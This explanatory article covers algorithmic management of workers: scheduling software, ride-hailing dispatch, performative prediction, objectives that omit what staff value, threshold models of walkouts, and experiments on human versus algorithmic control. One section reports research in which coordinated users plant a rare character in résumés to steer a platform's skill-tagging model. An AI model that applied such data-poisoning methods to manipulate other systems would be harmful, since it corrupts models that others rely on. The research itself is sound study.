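# How AI systems that manage organizations miss people's reactions to their decisions

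## What second-order reactions are and how software manages work

Algorithmic management is the use of software to do work that managers used to do, such as assigning tasks, setting shifts, and rating, paying and disciplining workers. Ride-hailing companies made it familiar, and ordinary employers in finance, communications and transport now use it too. The software is usually set up to improve something easy to measure, such as labour cost or delivery speed. The people it manages react to its decisions, and their reactions can undo part of the gain.

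A hypothetical supermarket has 40 part-time staff. Its manager used to write the rota by hand, with fixed shifts that came to 1,000 paid hours a week. New scheduling software forecasts customer numbers for each quarter of an hour and finds a rota that covers them with 900 hours. At $18 an hour the store saves $1,800 a week, and no other rota would cover the forecast more cheaply. But the software splits shifts, moves days off and publishes the rota only three days ahead. Within two months, staff are calling in sick for the second half of split shifts. The Saturday supervisor, tired of unstaffed tills, has begun to enter inflated forecasts. Five people quit, and replacing them costs $2,500 each, which cancels about seven weeks of savings. The software's arithmetic was correct, but it used an absence rate from the years of fixed rotas, which was partly a result of those rotas.

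The 100 hours saved are the *first-order effect*, the direct result the decision aims for. The sick calls, padded forecasts and resignations are *second-order reactions*. These are things people do or feel in response to a decision, and they then change its results. Reactions can also help, as when a driver hands out sweets and asks about the music because passengers leave ratings.

### The 2015 study and the management loop

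The term "algorithmic management" dates from *Working with Machines* (Lee, Kusbit and colleagues, 2015), a study of Uber and Lyft drivers. The paper used it for "software algorithms that assume managerial functions" and the institutional arrangements that support them. Computers were directing factory labour in the 1970s, and Lee and colleagues note that software already allocated or evaluated the work of subway engineers, baristas and parcel couriers. Ride-hailing brought the practice to a large workforce with hardly any supervisors. A few managers in each city oversaw hundreds or thousands of drivers, who had little direct contact with the company.

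Later definitions of algorithmic management are broader. *Algorithmic management in the workplace*, a working paper from the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), uses the term for any software that fully or partly automates a manager's traditional tasks, with or without artificial intelligence, which includes a simple rota program.

Such software works in a loop. It collects data, predicts demand, computes the plan that scores best and sends out instructions, and what people do next becomes data for the following round. At Uber and Lyft in 2014, the data included drivers' positions, passengers' requests, star ratings and each driver's acceptance rate (rides accepted divided by requests received). Fares rose where there were more requests than cars ("surge pricing"), and the app shaded those areas on the map to attract drivers. For each request, an algorithm picked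 a driver, usually the closest, though login time and mutual ratings also counted. The driver then had about 15 seconds to accept. The app had no button for refusing, so drivers who did not want a ride let the time run out. Low ratings or a low acceptance rate could lead to a review or deactivation, the platform's version of dismissal. In the supermarket, the loop is slower: the software uses till receipts to forecast demand and the forecast to set the rota. In both cases, the software's past decisions shape the data it learns from, a problem that theorists study as performative prediction.

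The computing step needs an *objective function*, the quantity that an optimizer has to make as large or as small as possible. The supermarket's software minimizes paid hours, on the condition that someone serves the forecast customers. Anything left out of both the objective and the conditions has no influence on the plan. Lee and colleagues attribute much of the trouble they found to the origin of these methods, which engineers first built for optimization problems "that involve non-human entities". A parcel, for example, does not react to being moved to a different van or to short notice of the change.

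### Quiet reactions, exit and voice

The usual vocabulary for dissatisfaction comes from the economist Albert Hirschman, who in 1970 distinguished *exit* (leaving) from *voice* (making the dissatisfaction known) and added *loyalty*, which keeps people in place while they wait for better times. Dan Farrell proposed a fourth response in 1983, *neglect*, in which employees stay and do the bare minimum. *Impact of Exchange Variables on Exit, Voice, Loyalty, and Neglect* (Rusbult, Farrell and colleagues, 1988) applied all four to declining job satisfaction. Management students now learn them as a grid, as in O'Reilly's *The Impact of Job Dissatisfaction*, which classes exit and voice as active, loyalty and neglect as passive, voice and loyalty as constructive, and exit and neglect as destructive.

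For work managed by software, *quiet reactions* is a better category than neglect. It covers reduced effort, gaming (meeting the letter of a rule or metric while defeating its purpose) and *override* (when a worker or manager departs from what the software recommends). Neglect is too narrow because a driver who games the dispatch system is putting effort into it, and a supervisor who overrides a forecast may be correcting a real mistake.

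The 2015 interviews contain all of these except organized protest. Some drivers gamed the software. When they wanted a break during a promotion that paid by the hour, they stayed logged in but parked between other drivers' cars, where they were unlikely to get requests. One driver had learned that Lyft widened his pick-up radius the longer he waited, so he switched the app off and on at traffic lights to reset it. Drivers also overrode the software by declining rides. One who could see three colleagues nearer to the passenger assumed a GPS fault and let the request lapse. Another once drove 17 miles to a pick-up without complaint because he could tell that nobody else was around. Both assignments were unattractive, but only the second made sense to the driver who received it. Lee and colleagues conclude that explanations could win more cooperation. They also found that the drivers who understood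 the algorithm best were able to work around it, so explanations may also increase gaming.

Exit includes quitting, but platform workers can also withdraw temporarily or from certain areas. Drivers logged off after a long trip to avoid picking up fares in an area they disliked, and some stayed away from the bar districts at night. Voice includes complaint, protest and unionizing. Drivers who had declined a ride for a reason they thought was good, such as women refusing male passengers who had no photo late at night, sometimes emailed the company asking that it not count against them. They often got no reply, and their acceptance rate fell by the same amount whatever the reason.

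The software can learn more from some reactions than from others. A resignation is clearly recorded in a database. A declined ride is recorded too, but the entry looks the same whether the driver was afraid, the driver was tired or the app froze. Complaints go to an inbox that isn't connected to any model. Loyalty is the hardest to detect, because a worker who is unhappy and waiting produces much the same data as one who is content.

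Hirschman's scheme needs one correction to fit employment. *Hirschman and voice* points out that employees' relations with employers differ fundamentally from customers' relations with firms, above all in power. Scholars generally accept that a firm will try to respond when its customers' preferences change, but an employer may not respond when staff are unhappy with the rota. Where speaking up is risky or useless and leaving is difficult, we should expect employees to express dissatisfaction in the quiet forms, which an optimizer is least equipped to recognize.

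### Three ways to fail

Some notation helps separate failures that look identical to people in the store. Let *x* be a schedule and *b* the staff's behaviour, meaning how often they are absent, how fast they work, and how many leave. The store's cost, *C*(*x*, *b*), depends on both. If behaviour responds to the schedule, *b* is a function of *x*, and the store's actual cost will be *C*(*x*, *b*(*x*)).

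The software may leave the reaction out and minimize *C*(*x*, *b*₀), where *b*₀ is a constant from past records, such as the supermarket's absence rate.

Alternatively, the software may represent the reaction but get it wrong, using an inaccurate estimate of *b*(*x*). Surge pricing, for example, is meant to produce a reaction. Its designers assumed that drivers would move towards higher fares, but more than half of the drivers whom Lee and colleagues interviewed were not influenced by it. The coloured surge areas appeared and disappeared too quickly, sometimes by the second, and a driver who reached one might get no request, or get one from outside the area at the ordinary fare. Some drivers thought surge prices were unfair to passengers, and others drove mainly for company and conversation.

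Finally, the software may predict the reaction correctly, but its objective may give that reaction no weight. Suppose the supermarket's system forecasts all five resignations, but *C* includes only the store's wage bill, and head office pays for recruitment. The rota that causes the five resignations is still the cheapest as measured by *C*.

Software has a blind spot only when it omits people's reactions or misestimates them. If the employer has the right forecast and ignores it, the software is doing what its owner asked, and whether anything has failed depends on whose interests one counts. If replacements are cheap and plentiful, the rota may be profitable even though it is bad for everyone who works it. A modeller can add reactions to a system that omits them, and better data or an experiment can correct a bad estimate. Neither fix will change a decision that gives the reactions no weight.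 For that, the employer would need a different objective and a reason to adopt it.

An employer can also foresee a reaction and try to suppress it. At Uber and Lyft, the short acceptance window and the acceptance-rate threshold made it hard for drivers to refuse rides and penalized them for doing so. This is evidence that the system was designed to account for refusals, whether or not the terms were fair.

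### How common the software is

The most recent data come from two employer surveys. *The AI Act may not reach most workplace surveillance* (Stan, 2026) reports that for the OECD's survey, the polling company Ipsos questioned mid-level managers at 6,047 firms in six countries between June and August 2024 about workplaces of 20 or more people. The questionnaire listed 15 uses, from allocating shifts to tracking fatigue, and a firm with any one of them counted as an adopter. The shares below come from the OECD's policy brief on the survey, except those for sanctions, which come from Stan.

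| Share of firms using software for | United States | France, Germany, Italy, Spain | Japan |
|---|---|---|---|
| any of the 15 uses | 90% | 79% | 40% |
| instructing workers | about 90% | 69% | 25% |
| monitoring workers | about 90% | 67% | 32% |
| evaluating workers | about 90% | 35% | 11% |
| sanctioning poor performance | 67% | 4% | 1% |

American and European workplaces differ more than the top row suggests. More than three quarters of the US firms use at least ten of the 15 tools, while firms in Europe typically use three to five. Stan reports that the OECD attributes the gap to regulation. In its brief, the OECD is more cautious about why firms avoid the more intrusive tools, and mentions attitudes and negotiation with staff as well as the law. Aloisi and De Stefano (2026) argue in *Algorithmic Bosses Need Workers at the Negotiating Table* that European rules still don't cover many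 of these systems.

Managers at firms without such software also gave their reasons for not using it. Cost ranked first in every country, and staff resistance ranked second in all but the United States. So some employers do anticipate a second-order reaction when deciding whether to buy the software.

The newer survey is a Flash Eurobarometer, a poll of small, medium-sized and mid-cap companies in the EU. The European Commission commissioned it and published it on 14 October 2026. EUbusiness' *42 per cent of smaller European companies use AI* (2026) reports that 42% use AI or algorithmic management and another 21% plan to. Nine in ten companies said that people make the decisions, and 49% do not trust automated systems with decisions about staff.

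The 42% includes customer-service chatbots, so it overstates how many companies use software to manage workers. EUbusiness reports performance monitoring (36%) and planning and staff scheduling (30%) as shares of all the companies interviewed, whereas The Brussels Times' *EU firms embrace AI tools, but trust in workforce decisions falters* (2026) reports them as shares of the companies that already use the tools. The second reading must be closer to right, because the same list puts customer service at 47%, which is more than the 42% of companies that use any of the tools. That would mean about 15% of the companies interviewed monitor performance with software and about 13% use it for planning and scheduling. A separate 2024 survey of European enterprises found algorithmic management in 14.5% of firms, according to the European Parliament's research service, EPRS (2025). A study for the European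 Commission, described by Desmarais (2025), found it in a quarter of workplaces.

Workers' answers avoid some of this trouble because workers are describing what happens to them. Eurofound's *Algorithmic management in European workplaces* (2026), from the EU agency for working conditions, reports that a computer program monitors the performance of 19% of EU employees, allocates tasks to 18% and sets the working hours of 10%. The survey comprised more than 36,600 interviews across 35 countries in 2024, according to Eurofound's *Prevalence of algorithmic management in the EU by sector (%)* (2026). EPRS drew a much higher figure, 42.3% of workers, from the same survey. It probably used a wider definition, because Eurofound's three shares add up to 47% and could yield 42.3% only if hardly anyone reported more than one of the functions.

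### What different kinds of evidence can show

Adoption figures count tools and give little information about how people respond to them. Researchers study those responses with several methods, which have different weaknesses. Interviews such as those of Lee and colleagues can uncover reactions that no one had thought to measure, and the reasons behind them, but a sample of 21 volunteers, 19 of them part-time, cannot show how common a reaction is. Large surveys can show this, but they cannot establish what causes the reaction. Eurofound, for example, finds more strain among employees whom software monitors, but employers may also choose to monitor jobs that were already strained. Laboratory experiments isolate a cause by assigning people to conditions at random, but the participants do not depend on the job for their income. Field experiments use random assignment in real workplaces, but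 they need an employer's agreement. Natural experiments use a change that the researchers did not control, such as a new law or a staggered roll-out, and depend on finding a fair comparison group. The choice of method can change the size of the measured effect. *AI and jobs*, a review of research on generative AI by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025), found productivity gains of 20 to 60% in controlled trials and 15 to 30% in field experiments, with generally lower gains in natural experiments. Reactions to management may well follow the opposite pattern, with the smallest effects in controlled trials, because a participant in a one-hour session has little time to grow resentful, look for another job or join a union.

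## Theory of why optimizers misjudge people who respond to them

A hypothetical shop has 100 staff on fixed shifts. Three quit in a typical month, and replacing each one costs $4,000 in recruitment and training. The shop's scheduling software then switches everyone to on-call shifts, which staff must keep free without knowing until the last minute whether they will work. The shop saves $12,000 a month by no longer paying people for quiet afternoons. But quits rise to seven a month, and the four extra departures cost $16,000, so the shop loses $4,000 a month on the change.

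The software counts the cost of quits, but it wrongly uses the same number of quits for every rota it considers. It estimates that number from last month's records. The table compares its estimates with what the shop actually spends each month on wages and departures.

| | Fixed shifts | On-call shifts |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate before the switch (3 quits either way) | $212,000 | $200,000 |
| Estimate after retraining (7 quits either way) | $228,000 | $216,000 |
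| Real cost | $212,000 | $216,000 |

A month after the switch, the software retrains on the new records, finds seven quits and raises its estimates for both kinds of rota by $16,000. On-call shifts still look $12,000 cheaper, as they would with any number of quits, because the software adds the same cost for quits to both estimates. Averaging the old and new records would give five quits and the same choice.

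Retraining even makes the software look more accurate. Its forecast of how many workers will quit is four too low in the first month and exactly right after that. Its estimate for fixed shifts is now $16,000 too high, but the shop no longer runs fixed shifts, so new records won't show the error.

### Performative prediction

*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) presents a general theory of "performative" predictions, which change the outcome when someone acts on them. In its opening example, a bank judges a loan applicant to be risky and charges a high interest rate, which makes the applicant more likely to default.

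The theory writes θ for the settings of the model in use. In the shop, θ is simply the choice of rota. The *distribution map*, D(θ), gives the data that appear once θ is in use, so D(fixed) centres on three quits a month and D(on-call) on seven. A loss function, ℓ(z; θ), measures how badly θ does on a piece of data z. The shop's loss is the month's wages plus $4,000 for each quit. The *performative risk* of θ is its average loss on the data that it brings about itself:

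PR(θ) = average of ℓ(z; θ), with z drawn from D(θ)

A model is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk. Fixed shifts are optimal here because they cost $212,000, while on-call shifts cost $216,000. A model is *performatively stable* if it is the best choice for the data it produces, with that data held constant. On-call shifts are stable because, in a month when seven people quit, the software calculates that fixed shifts would have cost $228,000. Fixed shifts are not stable because one round of retraining moves the shop away from them. Perdomo and colleagues point out that neither property implies the other in general, and in this shop neither schedule has both.

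Much of the theory concerns when retraining settles down. The main theorem says that it converges to a single stable point, whatever the starting point, if

ε < γ/β

Here ε is the sensitivity of the distribution map, the most the data can move per unit of change in the model. The constant γ measures how sharply the loss curves upward around its lowest point, and so how firmly a given set of data determines the best model. The constant β limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change when the model or the data change. Each round of retraining multiplies the distance between any two candidate models by at most εβ/γ. If εβ/γ is one half, ten rounds shrink the distance at least a thousandfold.

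When people react more strongly than this, retraining may never settle. In one of the paper's toy cases, the outcome is 0 whenever the forecast is at least one half and 1 whenever it is lower. A workplace version would be a forecast of whether Saturday will be short of staff. If the model predicts a shortage, the manager calls in extra people and the shortage doesn't happen. The retrained model then predicts full staffing, the manager calls nobody, and there is a shortage, so the next retraining reverses the forecast again. The forecast with the lowest performative risk is exactly one half, which always misses the outcome by one half.

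The shop's retraining converges in one step, but to the wrong rota. A second theorem from Perdomo and colleagues addresses that problem by guaranteeing that every stable point lies within 2*L*ε/γ of every optimum, where *L* is the most that the loss can rise for each unit of change in the data. Let θ be the share of shifts that are on call, from 0 to 1, and suppose that the first on-call shifts save the most. Wage savings are then $24,000θ − $12,000θ², which still comes to $12,000 when every shift is on call, and quits are 3 + 4θ. Retraining again ends at θ = 1, but the cheapest choice is θ = 1/3, which saves $6,667 in wages and costs $5,333 in extra departures. With *L* = 4,000, ε = 4 and γ = 24,000, the theorem guarantees that the two points are no more than 1.33 apart. Since θ can only range from 0 to 1, this rules nothing out. The bound is tight when people react weakly, but in that case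 the shop could have ignored their reaction anyway.

Theorists have since relaxed the conditions for stability. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) gives efficient ways to find stable predictors without the strong regularity conditions of the early work. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends stability to mixtures, in which an institution picks at random among several models, and its result holds for any distribution map. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) is about finding such mixtures while deploying as few models as possible. These papers make real progress on the Saturday problem, but in the shop, reaching a stable point faster means adopting on-call shifts sooner. The 2025 paper contrasts its method with a 2023 one by Kim and Perdomo, which reaches optimality by learning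 an approximation of the distribution map. In the shop, that would mean estimating one quit rate for fixed shifts and another for on-call shifts.

The theory also assumes that the distribution map stays the same over time. Under this assumption, if the shop went back to fixed shifts, quits would immediately return to three a month. But staff who remember the on-call months may no longer trust the rota and may behave differently. The map cannot account for this because it depends only on the current model.

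### Older relatives of the idea

The economist Robert Lucas made a similar objection to government forecasting in 1976. Economists estimated how households and firms behaved under existing policy, then used those estimates to predict the effects of a new one. But households and firms would adjust to the new policy, so the old estimates would no longer be accurate. The shop's quit rate is the same kind of estimate.

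Strategic classification is a narrower theory about people who change the information a model uses about them to get a better decision. For example, loan applicants might close a credit card before applying. Perdomo and colleagues prove that it is a special case of performative prediction, and they use it in their simulations. Starting with records of 18,357 borrowers, they let simulated applicants adjust three of the ten recorded features, such as the number of open credit lines, in response to the bank's model. Retraining settled within a few rounds when the adjustments were small and swung back and forth when they were large. A more gradual form of retraining also settled when the adjustments were small, even though none of the settings met the condition in its theorem, so the theoretical limits are probably cautious. The borrower records were real, but the simulated applicants changed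 their features according to a formula the researchers had written, and none of the changes affected whether an applicant would repay.

*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey of the field, denies that performative prediction merely repackages Goodhart's law, the saying that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The shop example shows why. Nobody there is gaming the quit figure, and seven people a month are leaving because they dislike the shifts.

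### What happens to anything the objective leaves out

The shop's software had at least one term for its staff, but *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) studies objectives that have no term for some of the things that matter. In the paper's model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, while the machine's objective rewards only some of them. All the attributes compete for a limited resource, so once that resource is fully used, more of one means less of another. Each attribute also has a minimum level.

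Their first theorem is that if the optimization settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its minimum. Suppose a missing attribute is still above its minimum. The machine can lower it slightly and use the freed resource to increase an attribute the objective includes. This raises the objective's score, so the optimization had not settled.

Suppose, for example, that a rota program has to minimize paid hours and that staff currently get seven days' notice of their shifts. Publishing the rota a day later allows a more recent sales forecast, which saves a few paid hours. The objective gives no value to notice, so the program publishes a day later. It keeps shortening the notice for the same reason until it reaches a legal minimum or the limits of the software. On this account, staff can lose notice without the program making an error or being hostile to them.

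Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell note that a missing attribute at its floor need not be a disaster. Their second theorem gives the conditions under which the person ends up below any given level of utility. The floor of some missing attribute has to be low enough, and pushing the world far in any direction has to end in a state that is either impossible or bad. This is typically because of diminishing returns, since the tenth hour cut from the rota is worth less than the first and harms staff more. They illustrate the result with a content recommendation system. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but include only revenue and engagement in the objective. Total value rises at first, then levels off and falls. A firm that tests a scheduling program for a few weeks could easily see only the rise.

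The model's assumptions are strong. Its optimizer keeps optimizing without limit, whereas a real scheduler chooses among a restricted set of rotas. The model also assumes a fixed resource, which rules out attributes that help each other. If predictable shifts make staff better at selling, a program that maximized sales might protect those shifts if it could detect the link. The theorem doesn't establish whether stable schedules have that effect, but field experiments have measured it.

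The people in this model don't react, either. The missing attributes are quantities that go down, and the people who lose them don't quit or complain. The omitted-attributes result therefore explains how the shop's software came to take away something that staff value, while performative prediction explains why the resulting resignations don't make it stop.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two remedies. The machine could hold constant every attribute the objective leaves out, but that is hard when the list is long and partly unknown. Alternatively, the person could revise the objective at regular intervals, each time rewarding whatever matters most then. This helps as long as the machine wastes nothing and changes the world slowly compared with how often the person steps in. The second condition is hard for employers to meet because rotas change weekly, while a resignation may come months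 after the rota that caused it. A manager who reviews the objective every month will therefore be looking at the effects of an earlier version.

### Why walkouts are harder to forecast than resignations

Suppose each of the shop's 100 staff has a 7% chance of quitting in a given month, and they decide independently. Nobody can predict who will leave, but the total will be between 2 and 12 in nearly every month. Errors in predicting individuals mostly cancel out, unless people watch one another before deciding, as they do before a strike or a collective refusal of shifts.

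The sociologist Mark Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) is the standard account of how people decide whether to join in collective behavior. A person's threshold is the number or proportion of others who must act before that person will. At that point, the benefits of joining start to exceed the drawbacks. Someone with a threshold of 0 will act even if no one else has, and someone with a threshold of 50 waits for 50 others.

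Suppose the 100 staff have thresholds of 0, 1, 2 and so on up to 99, and the action is refusing on-call shifts. The person with threshold 0 refuses, which is enough for the person with threshold 1 to refuse, and those two refusals are enough for the person with threshold 2. This continues until all 100 have refused. If the person with threshold 1 had a threshold of 2 instead, the first person would still refuse, but nobody would join, and the protest would end with one participant. The average threshold would rise only from 49.5 to 49.51. A staff survey would show that the two workforces were equally discontented, but a manager who saw only the refusals would conclude that one was furious and the other had a lone troublemaker.

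In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, Macy and Evtushenko (2020) state as a general rule that a cascade reaches everybody only if, at every level of participation along the way, more people have had their thresholds met than are already taking part. A single gap stops it. In their more extreme case, everyone in the group has a threshold of 1. All the members are eager, but nothing happens because nobody will go first, while the much less eager group with thresholds from 0 to 99 turns out in full. This illustrates Granovetter's claim in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* that knowing people's motives and beliefs is usually necessary to explain what a crowd does, but not sufficient, because one also needs to know how individual preferences combine.

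Whether people refuse also depends on whose refusals they know about. A night worker who would refuse once five others had may know of only two of the ten people who have already refused, and so keep complying. This could matter a good deal for couriers and drivers, who seldom meet at work.

However, the drop from 100 participants to one depends on Granovetter's unrealistic assumption that people act as soon as their threshold is met and never before. Macy and Evtushenko replaced this trigger with a probability that rises as participation approaches the threshold, and they allowed people to drop out again. At one of the noise levels they used, a person with a threshold of 2 who sees one colleague refusing has a 45% chance of joining in the next round, so the gap in the second workforce would be unlikely to hold back the refusals for long. In their simulations, a small amount of randomness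 removed most of the unpredictability, and the effect was stronger in larger groups. Randomness could also start a protest in a group with too few people willing to go first.

Small differences between workforces can decide the outcome but don't always, and both results come from simulated people. In either case, a forecaster would need to know the whole distribution of thresholds, not just the average, and have some idea of who influences whom. Employers can estimate a quit rate from records of past quits, but few have records of past walkouts, and a person's threshold doesn't show up in the data until they act on it.

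### What a coordinated group can do to an algorithm

Threshold models cover only how many people join. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) analyzes what a group of a given size can achieve against a firm that learns from the group's data. In its setup, a fraction α of a platform's users agree to alter their data in the same way, and the firm trains its model on the mixture of altered and ordinary data. The *critical mass* for a given success rate is the smallest α at which some strategy achieves that rate.

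One such strategy plants a signal. Freelancers might put an unusual character into their résumés so that the platform's model learns to associate it with a skill in demand. If members can change both the text and the label that the model learns from, and the firm's classifier is as good as the data allow, the critical mass for a success rate *S* is at most

Δξ / (1 − *S* + Δξ)

where ξ is the share of ordinary résumés that already carry the signal and Δ is how strongly the ordinary data favour some other label, from 0 to 1. If one résumé in a thousand happens to contain the character and Δ takes its highest value, about 1% of users are enough for 90% success. A rarer signal needs even fewer. One person acting alone gets nowhere, because a single résumé is lost among thousands.

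Hardt and colleagues tested this on nearly 30,000 real résumés from a freelancing platform, using a language model that tags each résumé with up to ten computing skills. They inserted a rare dash after every twentieth word and trained the model more than 2,000 times under different conditions. When they changed both text and labels, altering fewer than 125 résumés, or under 0.5% of the data, gave them consistent control over the model's output. Real freelancers can seldom change the labels. When the researchers changed only the text, they had to alter about 10% of the résumés in the target occupation, or 1% to 5% of the whole data set. Even then, they could get the chosen skill onto the model's list but not reliably to the top. Groups also had less influence over models with less training, so better-optimized systems were easier to steer.

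The researchers altered the résumés themselves, so the experiment shows what perfect coordination would do to a firm that takes no countermeasures. Neither condition is likely to last. *Sync or Sink* (2025) examined groups whose members carry out the plan imperfectly and found that mistakes in the labels did the most damage. It advises organizers to weigh recruiting more people against coordinating a smaller group better. A platform could counter the plan simply by deleting odd characters before training.

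Hardt and colleagues also give a simple condition for when joining is worthwhile. Members bear a burden, while outsiders get part of the benefit without it. If the burden is 0.2, on a scale where complete success is worth 1, and outsiders get half of the benefit, joining is worthwhile only once the group's success exceeds 0.4. Until the group is large enough to reach that level, people need some other reason to join. After that, it can sustain itself. This gives Granovetter's threshold an economic basis, although here everybody has the same threshold.

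### The #DeclineNow campaign

Some platforms set pay by a fixed rule, which couriers can try to exploit. In 2019 two couriers for DoorDash, the largest food delivery company in the United States, started a campaign called #DeclineNow. They believed that when a courier declined an order, the app offered it to someone else for perhaps 25 cents more, so they asked colleagues to decline everything under $7. A courier who does this alone gains nothing, because the higher offer goes to another person.

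*Decline Now* (Sigg, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2024) models the campaign mathematically. One order arrives every minute and takes half an hour to deliver, so 30 couriers can handle all the work. The app offers each order to a random idle courier. The pay starts at $4 and reaches $7 after 12 refusals in a row. Members of the campaign decline anything below $7, while outsiders accept any offer.

If there are 30 couriers or fewer, members of the campaign earn more however many join. Hardly any couriers are idle, so a member who declines an order gets the same order again until it pays $7. Members complete two orders an hour at $3 more each, so they earn $6 an hour more than outsiders, whose pay doesn't change.

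With more than 30 couriers, a refused order usually goes to somebody else. The chance that an order goes to members 13 times in a row, enough for 12 refusals and an acceptance, is about 1 in 8,000 if half of the idle couriers are members and about 1 in 4 if nine in ten are. Most of the pay increases then go to outsiders, who accept orders after members have raised the pay by refusing them. The campaign still raises the average earnings of all couriers whatever its size, but members may earn less than those who stay out.

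Sigg and colleagues derive a condition under which members are sure to do better than outsiders. The condition depends on pay and costs, but it can hold only if the members' share of the workforce is greater than 1 − 1/*d*, where *d* is the number of couriers divided by the number needed. If 30 couriers are needed, members must make up more than a third of a workforce of 45, more than half of 60, or more than two thirds of 90. The full condition is stricter. Since studies of gig work often find far more workers than jobs, the required groups may be very large. Sigg and colleagues suggest that members work in shifts. If 36 of 60 couriers belong to the campaign and split into two shifts, only 42 people are on the road at once, and *d* falls from 2 to 1.4. However, fewer members are then there to decline at any moment.

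The pay rule is an assumption that the researchers based on couriers' reports, because DoorDash's algorithm is not public. They also treat the company as fixed, assuming it won't change the rule in response to couriers. If the platform penalized low acceptance rates, as Uber and Lyft did in 2014, the calculation would be entirely different.

Sigg and colleagues cite one piece of field evidence, a comparison by couriers in a Facebook group. Accepting every order brought in $12.41 an hour before expenses, while declining the low-paying ones brought in $21.15. But a courier who turns down bad orders and waits for good ones would earn more even if refusals never raised anyone's pay, so the comparison supports being selective but provides little evidence about whether the campaign's collective mechanism works.

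### The size of real reactions

All of these models take the strength of people's reactions as an input. Perdomo and colleagues prove what follows from a given ε without estimating it for any workplace, and Granovetter's thresholds from 0 to 99 are a hypothetical example. Real workers can behave very differently from what a modeller would assume. *Pricing, bundling, and driver behavior in crowdsourced delivery* (2025) describes records from Meituan, China's largest food delivery platform, covering 654,343 offers to 4,955 couriers over eight days in October 2022. Couriers accepted 89.1% of the offers. Nearly a third of the couriers never declined one, and the median courier declined four. A model in which couriers turn down every poor offer would fit this behaviour badly. We cannot tell from the records whether the couriers were content, needed the money or feared a penalty, and each would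 imply a different response to a change in pay.

The theory applies to the shop however many extra quits the on-call shifts cause, but that number determines whether the software made the wrong choice. Savings of $12,000 cover the cost of exactly three extra quits a month. If the shifts cause two, the shop comes out $4,000 ahead, and the software has made the right choice for a bad reason. If they cause four, the shop loses $4,000.

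A single shop could not easily tell from its own records whether on-call shifts cause more quits than the break-even number. Quits vary by chance from month to month, typically by about two under fixed shifts and by two or three under on-call shifts. To distinguish four extra quits a month from the break-even figure of three, with the usual margin of two standard errors, the shop would need about 38 months of data under each schedule. A chain could collect as much data in one month from 38 pairs of similar shops if it chose at random which shop in each pair switched to on-call shifts. However, one month of data would miss workers who take longer than that to find another job and quit.

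## Laboratory and online experiments with AI managers

Experiments that compare human managers with software can measure how strongly people react, which theory cannot predict. The results so far conflict. In some experiments people resist an algorithmic manager more than a human one, and in others they accept lower pay from the algorithm without complaint.

### How people react to control by a person

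The usual baseline is an experiment without software, reported in *The Hidden Costs of Control* (2006). The economists Armin Falk and Michael Kosfeld paired each "agent", who had 120 points, with a "principal", who had none. The agent could give up any number of points, and the principal received two for each one. Before the agent chose, the principal could leave the agent free or impose a small minimum of 5, 10 or 20 points, depending on the version. Most agents gave less when the principal imposed a minimum, and most of those who did said they saw it as a sign of distrust and a restriction on their choice. A principal who assumed that agents cared only about money would impose the minimum, because such agents would give exactly that amount if it were imposed and nothing if left free.

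Suppose five agents would freely give 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 points, an average of 20. A minimum of 10 forces the first agent to give 10, which raises the average to 22 if the others give the same as before. If the three most generous agents each give 5 points less out of annoyance, the average falls to 19, and the principal would have done better without the minimum.

Economists explain the annoyance by *reciprocity*, people's tendency to answer kindness with kindness and unkindness with unkindness, even when doing so leaves them worse off. Reciprocity depends on what people believe about others' intentions. A minimum of 10 takes nothing from an agent who was going to give 30, but it suggests that the principal expected less. In a 2018 experiment by Burdin and colleagues, workers tried harder when their principal chose not to control them than when a neutral third party made the same choice.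 The workers had the same freedom in both cases, but they could take the choice as a sign of trust only when the principal made it.

*Procedural fairness* is how fair people find the way a decision was made, and *distributive fairness* is how fair they find the result. People may judge the procedure by whether the rule was the same for everyone, whether it used accurate information, and whether they had a say in it. An OECD experiment on consultation has tested the last of these. An agent could accept a minimum that applies to everybody but resent the same minimum if the principal imposed it only on them.

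Later experiments narrowed Falk and Kosfeld's finding, according to the review in *Performance consequences of automated workplace control* (Dorner and Fellner-Röhling, 2025). Ziegelmeyer and colleagues found in 2012 that people did reduce their effort in response to control, but not always by enough to cancel its direct benefit. Schnedler and Vadovic found in 2011 that this reduction disappeared when people thought the monitoring was legitimate. But even weak monitoring reduced effort between people with social ties. In a 2020 comparison, fewer people cut their effort in response to control online than in a laboratory. Many experiments with AI managers take place online, so they may understate the reaction.

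Average output can also hide which workers react. Herz and Zihlmann found in 2024 that monitoring reduced performance most among intrinsically motivated workers. An employer could therefore see steady average output while these workers were losing interest.

### A minimum set by a person or an algorithm

If a minimum work requirement offends people because of the intention behind it, they should mind less when an algorithm imposes it. Dorner and Fellner-Röhling tested this with 244 workers in Vienna, nearly all students, each paired online with a principal. The workers had 90 seconds to move up to 50 on-screen sliders exactly to their midpoints. Worker and principal each earned 12 points, or 6 euro cents, per slider. In some rounds the worker had to reach a minimum of 4, 13 or 26 sliders to be paid at all, while the principal still earned money for every slider. For 115 workers, the principal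 decided in each of five rounds whether the minimum applied, and for the other 129 an algorithm decided. The algorithm's choice was in effect a coin flip, but the participants did not know that.

The table shows how many more sliders each group placed than workers whom a human principal left free, after adjusting for age and gender.

| | Human principal decides | Algorithm decides |
|---|---|---|
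| No minimum | 0 (baseline) | +2.1 |
| Minimum applies | +2.4 | +2.3 |

Workers completed more work when a person imposed the minimum, by about 8% of average output, which is the opposite of Falk and Kosfeld's result. Output barely changed when the algorithm imposed it. The difference between these two responses falls just short of the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.058), and an analysis of the first round alone, planned in advance, found no effects. The size of the minimum also made no detectable difference, even though a minimum of 26 sliders was more than the average person had managed in a practice round.

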